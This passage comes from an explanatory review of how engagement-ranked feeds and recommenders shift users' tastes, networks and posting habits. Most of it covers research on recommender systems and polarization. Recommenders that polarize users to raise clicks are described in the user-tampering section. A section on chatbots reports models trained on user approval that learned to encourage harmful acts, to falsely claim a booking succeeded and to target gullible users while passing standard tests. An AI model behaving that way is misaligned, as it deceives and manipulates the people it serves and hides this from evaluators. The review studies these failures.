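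Most of these models also leave out engagement with posts that offend people, a simplification De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. If Dana replied to 55% of insults from strangers and 45% of her friends' posts, the same arithmetic would fill her feed with insults, making it narrower but no more agreeable.

### Nine versions of one news feed

Researchers at Cornell and the company Graze Social designed a small-scale experiment that resembles rerunning a social network's history to find out how much of it was luck, which nobody can do for X. The experiment uses Graze's Trending News feed on the social network Bluesky. Gaffney and colleagues (2026) registered it as *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*, with a trial period from 23 June to 23 September 2026.

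The plan randomly assigns about 9,000 users to nine separate versions of the feed, or worlds, and keeps them there. Three worlds use the existing rule, which ranks posts by interactions. The other six rank posts by interactions per showing, three with light smoothing and three with heavy smoothing. This comparison resembles the choice between total clicks and clicks per post in Dana's feed of comedy and news.

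Smoothing reduces the effect of chance on the scores of posts that have been shown only a few times. A post with two likes from four showings has a raw rate of 50%, which is probably a fluke. The researchers' measure of quality adds ten imaginary showings at the average like rate. If that average were 5%, the post's score would fall to 2.5 likes from 14 showings, or about 18%.

The experiment tests for cumulative advantage, in which early attention gives a post more exposure and therefore more attention. If quality alone decided which posts succeed, the same posts should do well in all three worlds that share a rule. Large differences between those worlds would suggest early luck. The researchers estimate quality separately, using the rate at which people interact with each post in a chronological news feed.

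The researchers expect ranking by interactions per showing to stop a few posts from taking most of the attention. They think it may also make success less predictable, because a new post's rate depends on the few people who happen to see it first. They will also record how often users see news outlets they have not seen recently, which is a closer measure of the narrowing in Dana's feed. Because posts drop out of the feed within 48 hours, the design is much better suited to measuring luck among posts than slow changes in what people like.

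## How a recommender that shapes preferences differs from a circle of friends

A group of friends can become politically uniform without anyone planning it, because a mild preference for similar people compounds as people meet through their friends. X's ranker can narrow Dana's feed just as gradually. But the ranker sorts posts by a score, and under some designs a change in Dana would raise that score. Computer scientists call this an incentive, meaning that a behaviour would improve the system's results, even if its designers never intended the behaviour and the system has not yet learned it.

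### Friends and rankers compared

| | Circle of friends | Engagement ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Dana and her friends, among the people they happen to meet | Software, from a few thousand candidate posts |
| Consent | Both people have to keep the friendship up | Neither Dana nor the author agrees to the match |
| Goal | None in common, since each person has their own aims | One score, built from predictions of what Dana will do |
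| Speed | Months or years | Every time she opens the app |
| People served | A handful | Every user of the platform |
| Visibility | Dana can list her friends and say how she met them | Dana sees the chosen posts, but not the scores or the rejected posts |

A friendship needs the consent of both people, so either can end it. If Dana's classmate tires of her politics, he can stop answering her, and she will probably notice. The stranger who mocked her party didn't choose to talk to her in particular, and she didn't ask to hear from them. The ranker showed her the post because it predicted that she would reply.

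A friend can learn from Dana's reactions that she can't resist a remark about baseball. X's ranker also uses the records of other users, so it can predict her response to a kind of post she has never seen. When X's engineers change a weight, every ranked feed on the platform changes at once, whereas a friend with poor judgment misleads only a few people.

Newspapers and television also adapt to their audiences, though an editor can't prepare a separate front page for Dana. Stray and colleagues point out that editors and producers chase ratings, which creates a similar feedback loop over longer periods.

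Friends do try to change each other. Dana's classmate may want her to join a campaign, while a colleague wishes she would talk about something else. Their aims conflict, and nobody combines them into a single goal. X's ranker scores each post by adding up predictions of how Dana will respond to it, counting only her next response. If a company extended the score to cover her later visits, a post could also gain points by changing how she responds to later posts.

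### What a change in taste is worth

Suppose a recommender can show Dana either varied or narrow content. Varied content gets an average of 0.5 clicks a round. Narrow content gets 0.4 in the first round, because she doesn't like it much yet. But seeing it changes her taste, so it gets 0.8 in every later round.

| Rounds counted | Total clicks, varied | Total clicks, narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
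| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

A system that looks one round ahead chooses varied content, but one that looks five rounds ahead chooses narrow content and changes Dana's preferences. In this example, looking two rounds ahead is enough. The system makes this choice just by comparing the totals, even if nobody programmed it to influence her.

When comedy took over Dana's feed in the earlier example, her taste stayed the same and the platform gained little. Here the system accepts a loss in the first round because the change in her taste will produce later gains that exceed it. If her taste could not change, narrow content would yield 0.4 in each of the five rounds, 2.0 in total, and the same system would choose varied content.

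### A recommender that plans ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) turn that comparison into a definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They study recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over time. They say that such a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations could not affect anyone's preferences. The five-round system above meets this definition.

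An example shows why it is hard to design a recommender that cannot gain by changing its users' interests. Two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other after seeing friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about federal politics. The students' actual interests are not in the record, yet they affect future clicks and can change with what the students read. The recommender can therefore increase its reward by changing those interests. Removing past responses from the record would not be practical, because the system could then learn nothing about what works.

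Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this by showing five simulated users 30 articles each, one at a time. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other two kinds. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

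The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles for the second quarter, although they seldom clicked them, and mostly left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse for right-wing users. If the last 15 articles were all left-wing, a strong-left user with fixed tastes would click about 6 of them, while one whose tastes had shifted to the limit would click about 11. The centrist could not be polarized this way, and the recommender served that user's existing taste.

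An auditor who looked only at the second quarter would find a feed full of opposing views and might praise it as balanced. Homophily doesn't work this way, because people seldom introduce a friend to people with opposing views in order to make the friend better company later.

The result depends on the backlash against opposing articles, which Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulation based on studies of social media users. The polarizing strategy earned only about as much reward as a much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best. This further concerns them, because repeated training runs arrived at the polarizing strategy even though a less manipulative one was available. It also suggests that a company could give up the strategy without losing much engagement.

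### How far from where, and at what price

Limiting such changes requires a way to measure them, preferably before a new recommender reaches real users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had offered and what users had chosen. The network learned to infer users' preferences and how they changed, so the researchers could use it to simulate the same users under a different recommender.

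The researchers compared the simulated preferences with what a user had wanted at the start and with what the user would have come to want if the recommendations had been random. They called the change under random recommendations a natural shift.

Testing the method required knowing users' true preferences, so the tests also used simulated users. These users tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The table shows the value of the items users chose over a session, measured first by their preferences at the time and then by the two reference points.

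| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that users would have considered worthless at the start. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. When the researchers added the two reference points to the planning system's goal, it stayed much closer to what users originally wanted, and engagement fell by 30%. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but it may matter to a company that sells advertising.

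A real company could not look up its users' true preferences. When the researchers used only the neural network's estimates, the unpenalised planning system got a combined score of 7.17 instead of its true 3.36, but it still ranked far below the penalised one.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation, so the experiment does not show how often that would happen in practice. Their second reference point, reading posts at random, is also artificial, because without X's ranker Dana would still be influenced by her friends, her newspapers and the evening news.

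### Satisfied with almost anything

A platform might hope to notice harmful changes because users would become less satisfied. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a reason to doubt this. They represent a user's preferences by a vector p and an item by a vector q, each of length 1. The user's liking for the item is the dot product p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user sees the item, her preferences become

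p + η(p · q)q,

rescaled to length 1. The number η sets how easily she changes. If she likes the item, she moves towards it, and if she dislikes it, she moves away. Suppose η is 0.1 and a recommender keeps showing Dana an item that she barely likes.

| Times shown | Dana's liking for the item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 1.00 |

The recommender would have reached nearly the same score with any other item she liked even slightly. Dean and Morgenstern proved that the total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long the recommender runs. Starting with the item closest to her taste keeps the shortfall smaller, but in the long run no one could tell from her ratings whether the recommender had matched her original taste or changed it.

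If the recommender gives each user the available item closest to their tastes, people with similar tastes can converge on the same item and lose their differences. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. This can happen without splitting a population into two camps, and every user would report being happy.

They then changed the goal to keeping users' preferences as they were at the start. Repeatedly showing the item closest to a user's taste fails, because it pulls her taste towards that item unless the two already match exactly. A random mix can do better. If Dana's taste lies midway between two fairly similar kinds of comedy, showing her both equally often makes their pulls roughly cancel. The proof requires that users become less impressionable over time, that the range of items is suitable, and that the recommender has a good estimate of each user's initial preferences. The model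 also leaves out boredom, although Dana would tire of a repeated item long before the fiftieth showing.

### Rankers that predict only the next action

Most of this matters little unless real feeds plan ahead. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as largely experimental and not yet in wide use. X's published score fits that description because it covers only the next response. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning systems, and Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper cites work at YouTube and Meta that improved real products. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much any given feed depends on reinforcement learning.

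But a company can get the results of planning without building a ranker that plans ahead. Suppose X tests two rankers on separate groups of users. Both optimise only for the next click, but one favours narrow content and the other varied content. If the test lasts one round, the varied ranker wins by 0.5 clicks to 0.4. If it lasts five rounds, the narrow one wins by 3.6 to 2.5, and X adopts it because the longer test also counts clicks from later rounds.

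*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this kind of selection. In one experiment, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it defects, it gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Because the researchers trained the programs only on the immediate reward, the programs should have learned to defect, and under ordinary training they did.

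The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate. Each still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate got better results, so they were more likely to be copied.

Selection was not always necessary. Another common learning method, also set to ignore the future, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards produced by earlier cooperation, and it wrongly attributed those rewards to its current move. A system that engineers design to be short-sighted may therefore still act in ways that raise its later rewards.

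Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Putting an article at the top of the page increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. When the simulation selected among 20 learners every ten steps, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Recommending had become easier partly because everyone else had left, much as clubs tend to lose the members who differ most from the rest.

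One possible remedy is to rotate the learners among different groups of users, so that none benefits from the changes it caused. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

Population-based training selects among rankers far more often than a company would by comparing two versions of a feed. A two-week product test cannot reward a ranker for a change in taste that takes a year. Krueger and colleagues show that selection can favour rankers that change their users, but it is not known whether any platform's tests have done so.

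Making every system and every test short-sighted would cause other problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so only a system that ignores later effects would choose it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring recommenders that look further ahead.

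### Chatbots trained on approval

The closest experiments to a feed that changes its users were done on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then repeated the process with new ones.

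In one setting, simulated users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to give such replies. In another, its attempt to book a ticket returned an error that the user could not see, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

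The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting respond well to harmful encouragement, and described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot gave those users harmful encouragement and gave the others sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A friend could do this only if they knew a gullible person and were willing to exploit them. The chatbot served everyone, so it could find the few people this worked on.

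Most of this is flattery or deceit, which can earn approval without changing what anyone wants. The users were all simulated, and the closest match to the example of varied and narrow content came from those who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. Longer conversations of up to ten exchanges did not make the chatbot much more harmful, possibly because training became unstable.

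Later work shows that chatbots flatter real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People trusted flattering models more. OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable model update in 2025. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve users' well-being, treats the company's rollbacks as a sign that training for short-term approval can work against users' long-term interests.

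Human approval may not be the main source of this habit, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on which answers people prefer. That later training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This weakens the case for blaming raters for the flattery in ordinary chatbots. It is less informative about what would happen if a company repeatedly trained a model on its own users' approval, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation.

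Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined people's ratings of replies. In the dataset with the strongest preference for agreement, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for agreement with true claims. But on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on replies, voters preferred agreement by 23.4 percentage points even when the user's claim about morals or relationships was wrong. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

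They also found that giving a model a profile of the user immediately before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. A chatbot can thus come to resemble a like-minded friend simply because its instructions describe the user.

### Which preferences to serve

Suppose narrow content has changed Dana, and she now clicks on it twice as often and enjoys it. In June she would have objected to the change, but by August she is glad of it. The change looks like an improvement when measured by clicks, because her clicks now reflect her August preferences.

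Even a person's explicit requests can leave the question open. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant can respect only one of her two wishes.

Their next example, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and converts him, and each later exposure is worth 100. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, three exposures total 100, so converting him scores higher than leaving him alone.

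Judging the system by what Bob wanted at first raises two problems. If he had started out as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would steer him back if he ever had doubts. The second problem, based on the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

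Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts, and found a fault in each.

| Judge the outcome by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| What the person wants at the end | Only the converted Bob's opinion counts, so one exposure is enough |
| What the person wanted at the start | The system locks in old views, or makes the poet miserable |
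| What the person would have wanted without the system | The system cannot help anyone improve on that |
| What the person wants at each moment, if the system leaves preferences to develop as they would without it | Often the system can do nothing at all |
| The person's next reaction only | The system chooses clickbait |
| The preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which those are |
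| Whether every self the person could become prefers it to inaction | The selves rarely agree, so again the system may do nothing |

The last rule at least permits some influence, which people often want. Students hope that a course will change what they find interesting, and patients go to therapy to stop wanting things that harm them. Many pleasures are also unpleasant at first. Someone might dislike statistics for a month and then enjoy it for the rest of her life, and her numbers would follow the same pattern as those in Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that changing the story behind the same numbers can turn objectionable influence into desirable influence.

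For the same reason, preventing all change in preferences would be a mistake. Under Dean and Morgenstern's goal of fixed preferences, it would be a failure if Dana learned something that altered her interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics on her own, but whose feed still treats her as uninterested. Krueger and colleagues prefer removing a system's incentive to change people to giving it an incentive to keep them the same, because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds.

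How a preference changes seems to matter more than how much it changes. If a friend takes Dana to the opera until she likes it, she knows what the friend is doing, can ask why and can refuse to go again. A student who signs up for statistics has agreed to be bored at first. Dana has much less chance to object when a feed gradually gives her a taste for political fights, since she sees neither the alternatives nor why the posts were chosen. She might still approve of the change if someone explained it to her, and her approval would be better evidence than her clicks. X's score gives a predicted click the same weight whether she has learned to enjoy political argument or merely can no longer leave it alone.

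## How ranking changes who is followed and what is posted

A feed can change which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, though both change more slowly than the ranking. The effect on follows can last. Dana followed four activists over the summer, and she would keep getting their posts if X switched its ranker off tomorrow. What accounts post can change because authors notice which posts get attention.

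### Suggesting friends of friends

Platforms recommend people as well as posts, through features such as Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow". A simple method is to count shared contacts. If 12 of the accounts Dana follows also follow Ruth and three follow Carl, the system suggests Ruth. Most of Dana's contacts are Democrats, and so are most of the people they follow, so the system will likely suggest mostly Democrats even though it uses no information about politics. The feature automates triadic closure, the forming of ties between people who share a contact, which can amplify a mild preference for similar people.

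The earlier toy network segregated only if people preferred their own kind, but it held their traits fixed, and opinions can change. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulated users who influence each other's opinions. Linking users who shared many contacts produced tight communities and more polarized opinions, even when nobody chose contacts by opinion. When some users shifted towards the opinions of outsiders they met and others shifted away, linking users with few contacts in common moderated opinions overall.

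The effect of suggesting new contacts also depends on the starting network. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated 400 users with about 5,500 links. Whenever a user accepted a suggested contact, they dropped an existing one at random. Suggestions strengthened echo chambers when most people already shared the opinion of their community but still had many links to other communities. If the communities were already separate, suggestions made little difference, and some recommendation methods even mixed them, because they could recommend distant people.

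Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of their contacts. The table shows how much one common recommender changed that correlation in the version of the simulation where users are influenced only by opinions fairly close to their own. In the last column, users were more likely to drop contacts they disagreed with.

| Starting network | Users drop contacts at random | Users tend to drop those they disagree with |
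|---|---|---|
| Little homophily, mixed communities | −0.03 | +0.64 |
| Strong homophily, mixed communities | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Strong homophily, separate communities | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The baseline runs had no suggestions and no unfollowing, so the last column combines the effects of both. Whom people unfollowed still mattered far more than whom the software suggested they follow. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a similar result from another simulation. When people were much more open to opinions like their own, opinions polarized less if a recommender suggested contacts than if contacts were fixed, because the recommender introduced them to more varied people.

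Friend-of-a-friend suggestions can also affect how many groups a network splits into. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) simulated networks under two rules. When users could link to anyone who agreed with them, the network typically split into two camps. When they could link only to friends of friends who agreed with them, it broke into many smaller groups. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that recommending links based on shared contacts fragmented the network, while basing them on shared opinions preserved a wider range of opinions.

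### Segregation before polarization

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, call a network segregated when people mostly follow others who think as they do, and polarized when opinions across the whole population have split into distinct groups. Either can happen first, so a network can become segregated before anyone's opinion has changed much.

In one simulation, 500 users each followed about 15 others and held an opinion between −1 and 1. At every step, a user saw posts from followed accounts and ten recommended posts, ignored any that differed from their own opinion by 0.45 or more, and moved their opinion a fraction α of the way towards the average of the rest. With probability q, the user also unfollowed someone whose post they disagreed with and followed whoever wrote a recommended post they agreed with.

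Whether opinions polarize before the network segregates depends largely on whether people change their opinions faster than their contacts. In two of the runs, q was 0.025, so a user replaced a contact about once every 40 steps. In one of these runs, α was 0.05. Over 40 steps, a user would move 87% of the way to the average of the agreeable posts if those posts stayed the same. Opinions polarized first in that run. In the other, α was 0.005, so the user would move only 18% of the way, and the network segregated first.

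Zhao and colleagues then compared recommending posts close to a user's opinion with recommending posts by people who shared the user's contacts. When opinions and contacts changed at similar speeds, matching by opinion made the network more likely to segregate first. Users always had a like-minded stranger to switch to, and in the runs where the network segregated first, they switched about a third earlier.

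Networks that segregated early nearly always reached a single shared opinion when users could not repost, but a substantial share ended in lasting groups with different opinions when they could. A repost can express an opinion further from a follower's own than anything the reposter would write, so users sometimes unfollowed people they agreed with for reposting something they disagreed with. Reposting raised the number of times users switched whom they followed by 34% in these networks.

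Nobody has fitted α and q to a real platform, so we can't tell from the model which order X follows. The model also gives every user the same tolerance, and no account in it gains a celebrity-sized following. But if real networks can segregate before opinions change, stable opinions in a survey would be weak evidence that a feed isn't changing its users' networks.

### What Twitter's suggestions did

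When Twitter introduced Who to Follow in 2010, users generally gained followers, but popular accounts gained the most. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) cites this earlier finding and adds the first audit of the feature's political effects. In autumn 2022, the researchers created 20 accounts, each of which began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Half then followed people Twitter suggested, while the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also sampled real followers of the same candidates.

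| Accounts followed | Same side, starting from a Democrat | Same side, starting from a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| People whom contacts retweeted | 51.2% | 78.9% |
| Real followers' choices | 46.7% | 42.5% |

The suggested accounts were more likely to follow one another than the retweeted ones, as the friend-of-a-friend models would predict, but they were less partisan, at least for accounts that started with a Republican. They also had far more followers, and very popular accounts may appeal to both parties. Accounts that started with a Republican and followed retweeted accounts could also have seen more tweets about false or misleading election stories, at 0.74% of the total compared with 0.21% for the accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions.

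The study used only twenty accounts, and Twitter suspended one of them. Each account started from a single politician, so chance could greatly affect whom it later followed, and two of the Republican accounts ended up following more people on the left than on the right. The accounts never liked or replied to anything. A real user gives the system more data and turns down many of its suggestions.

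### Learning what travels

Both authors and readers adapt to ranked feeds. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. A ranked feed could then do serious harm even if experiments found that it hardly changed its readers' beliefs. Moving a few thousand readers to a chronological feed does not change what authors gain from a popular post, so both groups in such an experiment still read posts written to do well in a ranked feed.

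Clementson's article is a commentary, but Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for the learning step in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted and the feedback their other tweets received.

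That effect is small, and people may have been angrier the next day for other reasons, such as a developing story. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Each participant scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often.

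In the second experiment, half the participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those. What people learn to post therefore depends on what gets rewarded, and a ranker influences the rewards by controlling how many people see each post. However, the participants were trying to win likes, so they learn from them more readily than someone who tweets mainly to vent.

People also copied what they saw. Participants whose 12 tweets had been mostly outraged favoured outrage by about five to one on their first choice, before anyone had liked anything. On Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to likes, perhaps because they already knew what their network expected. Changing the rewards might therefore have the least effect where outrage is most common. Ceylan and Wood (2026) add in *From Likes to Trusts* that sharing whatever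 grabs attention can become a habit, even if it is inaccurate.

Competition for views can lead authors to write angry posts even if none of them gains from it. Suppose three activists share 300 views in proportion to their posts' scores, where a calm post scores 1 and an angry one scores 2. Each dislikes writing angrily as much as losing 20 views. The table shows how many views one activist gets, minus 20 if their post is angry.

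| The other two write | She writes calmly | She writes angrily |
|---|---|---|
| Both calmly | 100 | 130 |
| One calmly, one angrily | 75 | 100 |
| Both angrily | 60 | 80 |

Each author does better by writing angrily, whatever the others do, so all three write angrily and end up with 80 each, when they could have had 100. If one refuses, she gets 60 and may give up posting. If she does, readers see angrier posts even if no author has learned anything.

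A feed can also give more exposure to authors who resemble the majority. In *Authenticity and exclusion*, Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024) simulated researchers on a platform with parts of Twitter's published recommender. About 80% belonged to a majority group. Both groups were equally interested in research, but each preferred a different one of two other topics. Majority users seldom engaged with minority colleagues' posts on the minority's preferred topic, so the recommender learned to show them less from those colleagues, including posts about research. Minority researchers whose interests were closer to the majority's kept more of their audience. The simulated researchers never changed what they posted, so the study shows an incentive to assimilate but not how many people would respond to it.

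In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts shared by people closer to the reader in the network. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, estimates that this made the audience for shared news more homophilous. Shaw also estimates that for every 1% rise in homophily, users' tendency to engage with news from their own side over news from the other side rose by 0.46%, counting only news they had seen. Their feeds had become slightly less one-sided, so more agreeable news in the feed cannot explain the change. Shaw attributes it to people sharing partisan articles more freely when they expect approval and little criticism.

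The estimate assumes that the update affected sharing only through homophily. But the update also cut the number of posts directly from publishers, which could have changed what people shared even if homophily had stayed the same.

### Five hundred simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simulated social network from nothing under several different rankers, which no platform will let outsiders do with its real network. Each of the 500 users was simulated by a language model with a persona drawn from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

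The users divided by party. Averaged over five runs, about 92% of follows stayed within the same political group. A tenth of the users had at least three quarters of all followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates.

This platform partly ranked posts by engagement, although Larooij and Törnberg describe it as having no recommendation algorithm. Each timeline held five posts from followed accounts and five from strangers, and the platform favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. When one of their six modifications showed the strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the partisan division did not shrink, so engagement ranking was not necessary for the division.

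| Modification | Followers of the most-followed user | Partisan division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 92% of follows within the group |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | No reduction |
| Less weight on popular posts | 132 | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| More posts showing empathy and reasoning | 168 | 87% of follows within the group |
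| Hidden follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | 192 | Little change |

Showing strangers' posts in chronological order spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Favouring posts with empathy and reasoning weakened that link but concentrated attention on fewer posts. Its effect on the partisan division is uncertain, because one of the five unmodified runs also came out at 87%.

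Larooij and Törnberg argue that reposting makes the network grow along partisan lines, because people repost what provokes them and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts. Among Duskin and colleagues' accounts, those that followed retweeted people fit this explanation, especially the Republican ones. However, the feed changes applied only to the five posts from strangers, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a platform re-ranked the whole feed.

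A simulation like this can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a divided network, but not that real networks divided for the same reason. A language model told to play a Democrat may follow other Democrats more consistently than Dana would, because it has little other information to base its choices on. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, which rules out a quirk of one model, but all three may share the same stereotype.

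Simulations can also mix the effect of which posts users see with the effect of how many they see. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), recommendations made simulated users more polarized but also gave them more to read. When the researchers equalized the number of posts, the difference in polarization shrank but did not disappear.

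Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave feeds of 40 real tweets to 13,835 users simulated by a language model and tested several ways to interest them in reliable news. Adding news posts increased engagement with news, as it had in an earlier experiment on people. Moving two added posts to the top of the feed worked about seven times as well as placing them at random, but the researchers had no human results to compare with this. The effect may differ in people, who favour the top of a feed partly because they stop scrolling, whereas the model received all 40 tweets at once.

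Li and colleagues recommend using simulated users to decide which designs to test on people first. The simulations are little help in predicting whether people would tolerate a design. Larooij and Törnberg's 500 simulated users could not leave the platform, whereas real users in Kalra's study in India used theirs less when their feeds were no longer ranked.

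## How one-sided feeds are, and how much the algorithm adds

Suppose 85% of the political articles Dana opens in a week favour her own side. Researchers have to compare her feed with a baseline to tell how much of that share is due to each of the people she follows, X's ranker and her own clicks.

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate how much a recommender adds. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A simple count attributes the visit to the hat's page to the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway.

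Researchers have used five main comparisons, and each leaves something out.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Platform records | What friends shared, what appeared and what users clicked | How earlier rankings affected friendships and clicks |
| Two feeds for one account | The ranked feed and the chronological one | What the user would click |
| Automated accounts | Recommendations to accounts with different histories | How people respond to recommendations |
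| Browser records of real people | What a site recommended and what people watched | What they would have watched otherwise |
| Counterfactual bots | A real person's viewing and a path of recommendations only | How the person came to have those tastes |

### From friends to clicks on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who all worked at Facebook, used the company's records in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* to track which news users' friends shared, which of it appeared in users' feeds, and which of it they clicked. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles, and 226,000 articles on subjects such as politics and world affairs that users shared between July 2014 and January 2015. They classified each article by the politics of the people who shared it, and called it cross-cutting for users on the other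 side.

The table shows how much of the news was cross-cutting at each stage. The last two rows are approximate, and come from applying the study's estimates for ranking and clicking to the share among friends' posts.

| Cross-cutting share of news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users saw what random people shared | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown after ranking | 22% | 34% |
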